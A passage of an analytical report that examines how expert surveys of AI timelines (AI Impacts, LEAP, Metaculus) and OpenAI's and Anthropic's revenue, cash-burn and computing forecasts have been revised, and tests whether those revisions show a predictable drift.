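Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt explain their revisions in detail, but they influence one another so much that their records amount to little more than one independent observation. A survey can draw on thousands of researchers, most of whom have never met. But different people answer each time, so the forecast date can move even if nobody has changed their mind.

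### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the fourth survey's results and the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from all four. Grace and colleagues, who ran the third survey, also gave the earlier dates for automating every occupation.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for all occupations | Years away |
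|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | after 2121 | over 105 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

In eight years the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. The date itself moved 19 years earlier, and 12 of those years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. (AI Impacts later got 2060 instead of 2059 from the 2022 answers, after changing its code and cleaning the data, which is why Grace and colleagues call this a 13-year change.)

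Three revisions in the same direction cannot establish a drift. The sign test gives p = 0.25. The mean revision is 6.3 years earlier, with a standard error of 3.0, so t is −2.1. With only three revisions, t would have to be below −4.3 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Both tests slightly understate the evidence for a drift, because a faultless forecaster's median would have moved later as the years passed without HLMI.

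The big revision of 2023 coincided with a change in the sample. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all authors at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues made no notable difference to opinion. Where people had studied made more difference, since respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. But even if the share of such respondents had risen from none to all, the forecast would have moved by only about 11 years, less than the actual change.

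The question's wording does not explain the revision either. Asking for probabilities produces later dates, but the half of the 2023 respondents who were asked that way still expected HLMI in less than 37 years, the estimate from both halves combined in 2022.

Forecasts of narrower milestones moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date moved one year earlier. If each task were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would have an 11% chance of occurring. The tasks moved less than HLMI partly because researchers expected most of them within ten years, which left fewer years to cut. Since the surveys were a year apart, the average wait for a task fell by about two years. The wait had typically been under 12 years, so this was a drop of at least a sixth, compared with about a third for HLMI.

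For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% the year before. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before it published those results, argues that such rates are normal for a survey of this size. To limit bias, AI Impacts pays respondents, sends reminders and describes the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI risk have no special reason to take part. Some bias remained in 2023, when people who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

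The samples probably also contain too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. If researchers at other leading companies think like Anthropic's staff, their gradual disappearance from the surveys would push the forecast HLMI date later. The field's expected date may therefore have moved earlier by more than the published series shows.

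AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026, 21 months later. The newest forecast in the series predates the delays that Kokotajlo and Lifland announced in 2025, so it is not evidence for or against them. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, the latest large survey available to them was still the one from 2023. An analyst should date each survey by when people answered it. Dating the 2042 forecast to September 2026 would make the last five-year revision seem to have taken almost three years, when it took 14 months.

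### Tasks and occupations

The December 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098, 56 years after their date for every task. Respondents who got the occupations question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that working through these examples may have changed people's answers, which is one possible cause of the gap. Some people may also have counted physical work under "occupations" but not under "tasks", or forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when automation would be feasible.

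The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and for the automation of all occupations narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, because the expected waits for both roughly halved over that period. Researchers did not become more consistent, since they put the automation of all occupations 3.8 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

The expected wait for full automation fell by about half in two years, whichever survey question an analyst follows. The inconsistency between the questions is therefore less of a problem for measuring revisions than for choosing a date to plan around, since these surveys don't establish whether AI researchers expect full automation in the 2040s or the 2090s.

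The direction of revision is less certain at other points of the distribution. For full automation of occupations, the 50% date moved earlier between 2016 and 2023 but the 10% date moved later, so an analyst who recorded only the 10% dates would have concluded that forecasts had moved later.

### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date from respondents' answers, and no respondent gave that year. Each person gave three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much each step affected the result.

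The combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced AI Impacts' gamma distributions with curves that match all three points exactly. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it cannot in general pass through three points, and some of the individual fits were terrible. One respondent had put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

The method of combining the curves matters far more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When respondents were asked for the year when the probability of HLMI would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years away and the mean was 1,310. For occupations, the mean was 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, since nobody can go above 100%, but it gives different answers from taking the median respondent's probability. A confident minority pulls the average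 above the median in the early years, and a doubtful minority keeps it below the median in later years.

Adamczewski preferred the median, and he also pooled the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two ways of asking the same thing:

| Method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
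| Both questions pooled, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published date for occupations was 2116, so even his rerun of the original method differs by six years.)

Adamczewski does not present 2073 as the right answer, and he had only moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement and very low confidence that the median was. But his date is 26 years later than the published 2047 and comes from the same people's answers, so the choice of method can move the date by more than all the revisions between 2016 and 2024 combined. Comparing the 2022 survey's 2059 with Adamczewski's 2073 would show a 14-year delay, whereas under AI Impacts' own method the date moved 12 years earlier over the same period. He wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future surveys. An analyst would do well to rerun all four surveys with identical settings before testing the series for drift.

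His table also helps explain why the date for occupations moves so much. The average probability rises by 30 points between 2051 and 2110, or about half a point a year, so if every respondent became five points more confident, the 50% date would move about ten years earlier. The same change would move the HLMI date by less than three years, because the HLMI curve is much steeper before 2047. The 48-year drop in the occupations date between 2022 and 2023 may therefore reflect a fairly modest change in what people believed. The probability of arrival by a fixed year would have changed in proportion to their beliefs.

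Articles seldom report the later date, the one for occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. He would prefer that people quote two points instead of a single year and also show how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

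### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and a sample of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first question the institute asked the panel twice, in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026.

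The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's forecast hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

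This comparison is much better controlled than any in the AI Impacts series, because the same respondents forecast for the same target year both times. The scale is a weaker point, because averaging treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture.

Individual panelists disagreed about the direction, though. About 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If those shares apply to the 264 panelists, that is about 40 people against 29. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 23% of the time if the two directions were equally likely. Smaller changes must also have contributed to the rise in the averages. This was a single revision by people who had all watched the same nine months of AI progress, so it cannot show whether the next one will also be upward.

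In the same wave, the institute asked when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. At the time, Kokotajlo's inferred median for TED-AI was about mid-2029 and Lifland's was about mid-2033.

The true gap is larger than that, because the panelists gave dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave this only an 80% chance. Somebody with those beliefs reaches an overall probability of 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057. (This treats the medians of separate answers as one person's beliefs, so it is rough.)

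Different definitions of AGI explain little of the gap between the forecasts. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas TED-AI has to match the top experts, which is harder. LEAP also limits cost and requires most panelists to agree that AGI exists. These conditions could cause some delay, but hardly two decades for anyone who expects TED-AI around 2030.

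Most of the difference seems to be real disagreement about AI. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% reliability, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Kokotajlo had just put his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028, and he requires it to complete one-year tasks with the same reliability. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or eight doublings of an eight-hour task. At METR's historical rate of one doubling every seven months, models on the experts' timeline would reach one-year tasks around the end of 2034. That is some 15 years before 2050, so the experts must expect either slower progress or great difficulty in extending AI from software to all other office work.

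The panel and the named forecasters also entered the record differently. The institute recruited panelists, many of them from outside AI, for their expertise or forecasting results. The named forecasters chose to publish, and someone who expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to publish quarterly updates.

LEAP's AGI dates cannot show a drift, because there is only one set of them. The eight-year difference between the AI Impacts respondents' date of 2042, given in December 2024, and the LEAP experts' date of 2050, given in spring 2026, does not establish a delay, because the people, the event and the condition were all different.

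Using figures from another poll would give the opposite result. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The middle respondent therefore expected it around 2029–2031, more than a decade earlier than in the AI Impacts survey. But the poll was small, and its definition of AGI required only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Two polls of experts taken six months apart can differ by about 20 years, as much as the AI Impacts date moved in eight years.

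### Metaculus

Metaculus has tracked forecasts of AGI since 2020, with separate questions for a weaker version and a stronger one that includes a robotics test. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on thresholds like these went from 50 years away to five as of 2025, even where they included robotics. If the first figure dates from 2020, the forecast moved from about 2070 to about 2030. The wait fell more than in the AI Impacts surveys, where it went from 45 years to 18 over a longer period.

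Comparing the forecast at only two dates cannot show whether it moved earlier in a predictable way or shifted suddenly after a few surprises. It also cannot show whether the group of forecasters changed. Anyone can join Metaculus, nobody has to keep a forecast up to date, and the site gives more weight to recent predictions. A surge of interest in AI could easily bring in newcomers who are more impressed by AI than the existing forecasters are, and the resulting change in the combined forecast would look as if the existing forecasters had revised their views.

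A matched sample would show how much of the fall came from people changing their minds. Metaculus keeps dated predictions for each account, so in principle someone could compute revisions for only the users who forecast both before and after a given event. But the people who returned to update might be the ones whose minds had changed most.

### "Always twenty years away"

Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions of when AI will arrive tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks.

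The usual evidence is a collection of predictions by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, published in 2012 as *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. Of its 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years in the future, and experts' predictions looked much like non-experts'. This suggests a habit of predicting AI at about that distance, but the collection consists mostly of single statements by different people, so it contains few revisions. It also draws on people who chose to name a date in public, and a prediction of AI in 20 years is more likely to be published than a prediction that it will take 90 years or never happen.

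Even a predicted wait that never changes does not prove that the forecasts are wrong, because the wait would also stay the same under a constant hazard, where AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. If the median wait is 20 years, there is a one-in-eight chance that 60 years will pass without AI, since each of the three 20-year periods has an even chance of passing without it.

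Armstrong and Sotala also tested a more cynical explanation, the Maes–Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to this law, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they expect to die, so that they can still benefit from it. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies and found no cluster of predictions just before the end of the predictors' expected lifetimes.

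Polls are better evidence than collected statements, because they include people who would never have volunteered a date. Müller and Bostrom describe four earlier polls besides their own, and the answers do not stay near 20 or 25 years:

| Poll | Event | Middle answer | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Intelligence at adult human level | 50 years | 50 |
| 2006 | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence, at the earliest | over 50 years | over 50 |
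| 2009 | Passing a Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Most human professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 | about 27 |

In 1972, amid great dispute about AI's prospects, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Only about 29% of the answers that Müller and Bostrom reproduce put AI 20 years away or less. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those voting said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate all of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Many experts in those years evidently thought AI was much further off than the joke that it is always 20 years away suggests.

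Müller and Bostrom's own poll comes closest to 25 years, and the choice of respondents affected its result. They invited four groups and got 170 replies. People who had attended AGI conferences sent 72 of these, a 65% response rate, and their median date was 2040. Members of a Greek association of AI researchers sent only 26, a 10% response rate, and their median was 2050. Respondents from the 100 most-cited living authors in AI also gave a median of 2050, or 37 years away. With so many replies from conference attendees, the combined median was 2040.

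Experts gave a date of 2040 in this poll (2012–13), and dates of 2061 in 2016 and 2042 in 2024 in the AI Impacts series. Most of the apparent delay between the first two dates could come from the surveys' different definitions. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do *most* professions as well as a *typical* person, while AI Impacts asked about machines that could do *every* task *better* and more cheaply than people.

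The AI Impacts surveys, which asked nearly identical questions each time, do not support the joke that AI is always twenty years away. If HLMI had stayed 45 years away, as in the 2016 survey, the 2024 respondents would have said 2069, but they said 2042. The wait changed less between 2016 and 2022, but it still shrank by eight years as the predicted date moved two years earlier. The surveys do not fit the Maes–Garreau law either, which holds that people predict AI will arrive shortly before they expect to die. A researcher in their thirties can expect to live roughly another 45 or 50 years, so the 2016 forecast was about what the law predicts, but the 2024 forecast of 18 years falls long before most respondents expect to die. The wait is now close to twenty years only because researchers have cut their forecast by more than half since 2016.

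## Projections of AI revenue, spending and profit

Readers will be able to check a forecast of 2026 revenue within a few months, but they cannot yet check the surveys' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). OpenAI and Anthropic also replace their forecasts several times a year, so their records contain both forecast errors and revisions. Since early 2025 both companies have mostly raised their revenue forecasts. They have also warned investors that they would burn more cash than planned.

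### Revenue by target year

Journalists obtained nearly all of these forecasts from leaked documents or unnamed people. The Information, a technology news site, reported in January 2026 that Anthropic expected up to $18 billion that year and $55 billion in 2027. The latest figure for 2028 comes from Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

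*How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) discusses an April 2025 forecast for OpenAI. The February 2026 figures come from *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (The Decoder, 2026) and *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (CNA, 2026) describes a company presentation from July, and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives the figures reported in December. *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (Understanding AI, 2025) includes both companies' earlier goals for 2026.

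| Company | Target year | Forecast made | Revenue | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2026 | late 2025 | $15bn | company goal |
| | | January 2026 | up to $18bn | probably high |
| | 2027 | early 2025 | $12bn | base |
| | | early 2025 | $34.5bn | high |
| | | January 2026 | $55bn | not stated |
| | 2028 | November 2025 | up to $70bn | high |
| | | August 2026 | $190–200bn | not stated |
| OpenAI | 2026 | late 2025 | $30bn | company goal |
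| | | February 2026 | $30bn | not stated |
| | | July 2026 | $36bn | not stated |
| | | December 2026 | $35bn | not stated |
| | 2027 | February 2026 | $62bn | not stated |
| | | December 2026 | $105bn | not stated |
| | 2029 | April 2025 | $125–129bn | not stated |
| | 2030 | February 2026 | over $280bn | not stated |
| | | July 2026 | $350bn | not stated |

The size of the revision to Anthropic's 2027 forecast depends on which earlier figure is used. The new forecast of $55 billion is 4.6 times the earlier base case of $12 billion, but only 1.6 times the earlier high case of $34.5 billion. The comparison with the high case is probably fairer, because the $55 billion seems to belong to the same projection as the 2026 figure of "as much as" $18 billion, which sounds like a high case. The ambiguity matters less for 2028. The earlier 2028 figure was a high case, so if the new one is a base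 case, the like-for-like increase was even larger than the apparent 2.7 to 2.9 times.

In February 2026 OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for the next five years by about 27%, according to The Information. Nearly all of the increase seems to have been in 2028, 2029 and 2030. Fortune (2025) had reported in November that OpenAI expected to burn cash equal to 57% of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027. OpenAI's forecasts from the third quarter of 2025 put the burn at $17 billion and $35 billion in those years. Together these figures imply revenue of about $30 billion and $61 billion, almost the same as the $30 billion and $62 billion in the February forecast.

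In July it raised its forecasts for the near years too. The 2026 forecast rose by 20% and the 2030 forecast by up to 25%, so the 2030 figure was still a little over nine times the 2026 figure. By December its forecast for 2027 was 69% higher than in February. The only cut in the table is to the 2026 forecast, from $36 billion to $35 billion, and rounding could account for most of that.

One public statement doesn't fit this steady rise. Tunguz, an investor who tallied OpenAI's computing contracts in late 2025, mentions an announcement that the company would hit $100 billion in 2027. Adding that figure to the series would make the next forecast, February's $62 billion, a cut of 38%. But the $100 billion may have been a run rate reached during 2027, which would be well above that year's revenue.

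OpenAI's short-range forecasts have been fairly accurate. Its 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, $100 million more than it had forecast, and it now expects to beat its February forecast for 2026 by about 17%. Anthropic's forecasts were far too low. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gives its revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 as $4.8 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. The total is $33.2 billion, and Anthropic had expected at most $18 billion for the whole year. The brokerage New Street expects Anthropic's 2026 revenue to reach $53 billion (*New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*, CNA, 2026), about what Anthropic in January expected for 2027.

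OpenAI also missed important internal targets for revenue and adoption, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (Chivers, 2026). Yet by July it had raised its revenue forecast for the year. Managers often set targets above what they expect, so a company can miss a target without having to lower its forecast. OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still at 910 million the following February, but it beat its 2025 revenue forecast.

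In February, OpenAI forecast revenue of about $280 billion for 2030, with $15 billion of it coming from hardware and other new products. Cancelling all of those products would lower the forecast by only about 5%.

### Cash burn and the date of profit

*Cash burn* is the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in. The table compares OpenAI's forecasts in billions of dollars, with burn as a negative number, because ratios work badly when a forecast can change from a loss to a gain. The first three rows come from The Decoder, and the last column is the sum of the yearly figures. The totals for May and July come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026).

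| Forecast made | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −8 | −20 | −11 | +12 | +41 | +14 |
| Third quarter 2025 | −17 | −35 | −47 | −8 | +38 | −69 |
| Early 2026 | −25 | −57 | −85 | −51 | +39 | −179 |
| May 2026 | | | | | | −305 |
| July 2026 | | | | | | −278 |
| December 2026 | −45 | −40 | | | | |

Over one year, OpenAI raised its forecast of its 2028 cash burn from $11 billion to $47 billion and then to $85 billion, and moved its first year of positive cash flow from 2029 to 2030. Its forecast for 2030 stayed within a $3 billion range while its forecasts for every earlier year got worse, so the 2030 figure looks more like a goal than an estimate.

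Some of the extra cash burn was a response to strong demand. According to Muppidi, in *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029*, ChatGPT's revenue in September 2025 was growing faster than OpenAI had projected, but computing costs were going to rise even faster. Lower margins than planned also added to the burn. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of providing the service, was 33% in 2025 against a target of 46%. When demand exceeded expectations, OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice, and the cost of running its models quadrupled. It also gave up its goal of a 70% margin by 2029 and now expects between 52% and 67%.

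The July forecast was $27 billion better than the one from May but about $100 billion worse than the one from early 2026, so whether it was an improvement depends on the starting point. The May and July totals are for free cash flow, and if the earlier forecasts used a different definition, part of the change between early 2026 and May isn't a revision. Over the whole series, the five-year total got worse three times and better once, which is not significant on a sign test (p = 0.63). The total worsened by an average of $73 billion per revision, which is also not significant with only four revisions (t = −2.1).

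In December OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than the $25 billion it had forecast early in the year. But it also expected to burn only $40 billion in 2027 instead of $57 billion. The total for the two years therefore rose from $82 billion to just $85 billion, which suggests that OpenAI spent much of the money sooner than planned. The burn as a share of revenue tells the same story:

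| Forecast made | Burn in 2026 as a share of revenue | Burn in 2027 as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 57% | 57% |
| Early 2026 | 83% | 92% |
| December 2026 | 129% | 38% |

In January 2026, Anthropic also raised its revenue forecast but postponed the year in which it expected positive cash flow from 2027 to 2028, because its costs were growing faster than its sales. In the projections that Fortune described two months earlier, however, Anthropic already expected to burn cash equal to 9% of its revenue in 2027, so there was hardly any delay compared with those projections.

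Anthropic's results have since been better than the later date would suggest, though not consistently. It generated about $2.6 billion of cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). That figure excludes investment in equipment, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has reached positive free cash flow. Financial Express (2026) reported that Anthropic was on track for its first operating profit, of $559 million, in the second quarter, but in the third it made an operating loss of $567 million.

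PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion. Dina's article, which includes stock-based compensation, puts it at about $13.5 billion. Comparing PYMNTS's second-quarter loss of $10.1 billion with Dina's third-quarter figure would make the loss appear to have grown by a third. Using PYMNTS's figures for both quarters, the loss grew by 8% but fell as a share of revenue, from 150% to 109%.

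### The computing budget

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. It had previously spoken of more than $1.4 trillion in commitments, so the new figure looked like a cut of 57%.

The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures cover different periods. Fortune described the $1.4 trillion as commitments over eight years, which would run to about 2033. If OpenAI spread them evenly, about $875 billion would fall before the end of 2030, and $600 billion would be a smaller cut, of 31%. But the spending probably starts small and grows. Tunguz looked at contracts worth $1.15 trillion, running to 2035, and guessed that OpenAI would spend $6 billion in 2025, $50 billion in 2027, $112 billion in 2028, $173 billion in 2029 and $295 billion in 2030. Those years total $636 billion even without 2026, so on such a schedule $600 billion by 2030 was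 hardly a cut.

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the July presentation had raised the plan again, to $856 billion. This was 43% more than the $600 billion figure and 29% more than the $665 billion that The Information gave in February as the cost of training and running OpenAI's AI through 2030.

A larger computing budget can reflect a better or worse business outlook, since companies buy computing for customers they expect to have. By OpenAI's July figures, computing would cost slightly more than its entire revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, and $262 billion of other spending would bring the shortfall to $278 billion. An analyst checking whether the outlook got worse should therefore look at the shortfall or margins rather than the computing budget alone.

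### Outsiders' forecasts and the outcomes

Outsiders mostly underestimated AI revenue as well. *AI 2027* projected that its leading company would have a $38 billion run rate in September 2026, but Anthropic reached $47 billion in May. OpenAI would also have beaten the projection, even after the press corrected its run rate in October from about $68 billion to $50 billion. Yet when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first graded the scenario in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that progress across all its quantitative measures was only about 65% of the predicted pace.

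Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed that around July and reached $105 billion by August. The error will be larger by the end of the year. OpenAI expects revenue of $13 billion in the fourth quarter, and if Anthropic's revenue only matched its third quarter, their combined run rate would be about $120 billion, a third more than the superforecasters expected. Their low revenue forecast fits Todd's finding that superforecasters generally underestimated AI more than experts did.

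Early in 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI. Since reaching $1 billion in run-rate revenue, Anthropic had grown about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold, which implied that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. Anthropic was ahead by May. Epoch AI had called this an aggressive way to forecast revenue, because growth that fast often slows as a company gets bigger, and there were weak signs that Anthropic's had already slowed to seven-fold a year. But Anthropic grew even faster than the extrapolation. Ten-fold annual growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025 would have given about $34 billion by the end of July, and the actual figure was $65 billion.

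Cautious revenue forecasts were reasonable given the history of other companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue extremely rarely grow by over 100% a year, and that mature technology giants have recently grown by 20–30%. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye conclude that the two are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. An outsider who relied on the record of earlier companies would have wrongly forecast a slowdown each year.

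Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, and its reported revenue may have overtaken OpenAI's earlier as a result. The accounting difference cannot explain much of Anthropic's sevenfold increase since December unless cloud sales became a far larger part of its business.

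Battelle's criticism of OpenAI's April 2025 forecast also shows how much expectations have changed. He called the forecast of $129 billion in revenue in 2029 a fantasy, since OpenAI would have to double its revenue every year for five years from less than $4 billion in 2024. Doubling would have brought revenue to about $16 billion in 2026, but OpenAI now expects $35 billion that year. That would put it about a year ahead of the path Battelle thought impossible, though it is still unknown whether OpenAI can keep this up until 2029.

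### Whether the increases were predictable

At the end of 2025, Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both reach their 2026 revenue goals of $30 billion and $15 billion. If those goals were median forecasts, each company would have an even chance of reaching its own, and the chance of both succeeding would be at most 50% and usually less, so Lee must have thought the goals were low. Anthropic passed its goal in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI expects to beat its own comfortably.

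An observer could have reached the same view from Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for four times or less, both well below their trends, so both were assuming a slowdown that had not yet clearly started. Someone who expected the trends to continue for another year would have predicted that both companies would raise their forecasts, and they did.

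This is some evidence of drift in the strict sense, but the record is very short. In the table of revenue forecasts, Anthropic has clearly raised its figures twice since the start of 2026, in January and August, and OpenAI has done so twice, in February and July. If increases and cuts were equally likely, all four revisions would go in the same direction 12.5% of the time. The companies also sell similar products to similar customers, so the winter and summer revisions amount to about two independent observations.

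A single surprise could explain much of the increase too. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which write software with little supervision, may have crossed a threshold when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Revenue jumped similarly after ChatGPT's launch, growing more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024. If few people could have foreseen the 2026 jump, forecasters made no systematic mistake by missing it. A company that reports its most likely outcome will also raise its forecast on average when there is a small chance of a very large success, as in the hypothetical product launch described earlier.

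### Slower growth and higher forecasts

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to a little over $5 billion.

But a slowdown lowers a forecast only if the forecaster had expected faster growth. In January, Anthropic expected its revenue to quadruple in 2026 and triple in 2027. Growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, which is still faster than Anthropic expected. Growth at the second quarter's rate would have multiplied it by about 35.

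The level of revenue matters even more, because at $17 billion a quarter Anthropic would have revenue of $68 billion in 2027 without further growth, compared with the $55 billion it forecast in January. To reach its August forecast of $190–200 billion for 2028, it needs to grow about 15% a quarter from here, a third of its growth rate in the third quarter. Analysts expect such a slowdown. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, gives their consensus as $54.6 billion for 2026 and $126.9 billion for 2027, which implies growth of about 25% in the fourth quarter and 17% a quarter during 2027. The 13 analysts' estimates for 2027 range from $105 billion to $153.9 billion.

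The August forecast was older than the third-quarter results, so it doesn't tell us what Anthropic made of the slowdown. The next vintage will.

Anthropic's growth could have slowed partly because some revenue went to OpenAI instead. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, after it released new models and cut prices aggressively. OpenAI's forecast for the year implies revenue of roughly $5.3 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. Adding Anthropic's revenue gives combined totals of about $10 billion, $18 billion and $27 billion for the three quarters, or growth of around 80% and then 47%. Combined growth therefore also slowed, though less than Anthropic's did alone.

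### Forecasts written for investors

OpenAI and Anthropic prepared most of these figures for potential investors. OpenAI's February forecast became public while the company was negotiating a funding round of more than $100 billion. Its July presentation became public while it was in talks with investors about a valuation of $1.2 trillion. Anthropic told prospective shareholders its third-quarter revenue at a private meeting before its IPO. Wheatley points out that the source of that figure did not say whether it was gross or net.

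A higher forecast can directly raise the price investors will pay. Financial Express reported that bankers and investors valued Anthropic at a multiple of its forecast revenue, looking as far ahead as 2028. The $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought in November 2026 was about seven times the August forecast of 2028 revenue, but 20 times the forecast from November 2025.

Goldman Sachs has a motive to forecast high revenue for Anthropic because it is a lead bank on the company's IPO. It forecast revenue of $685 billion in 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*), 36% more than New Street's forecast of $505 billion for the same year. Over four years, that gap requires only about 8% more growth a year, so it could come from an honest difference of opinion as easily as from a wish to promote the IPO.

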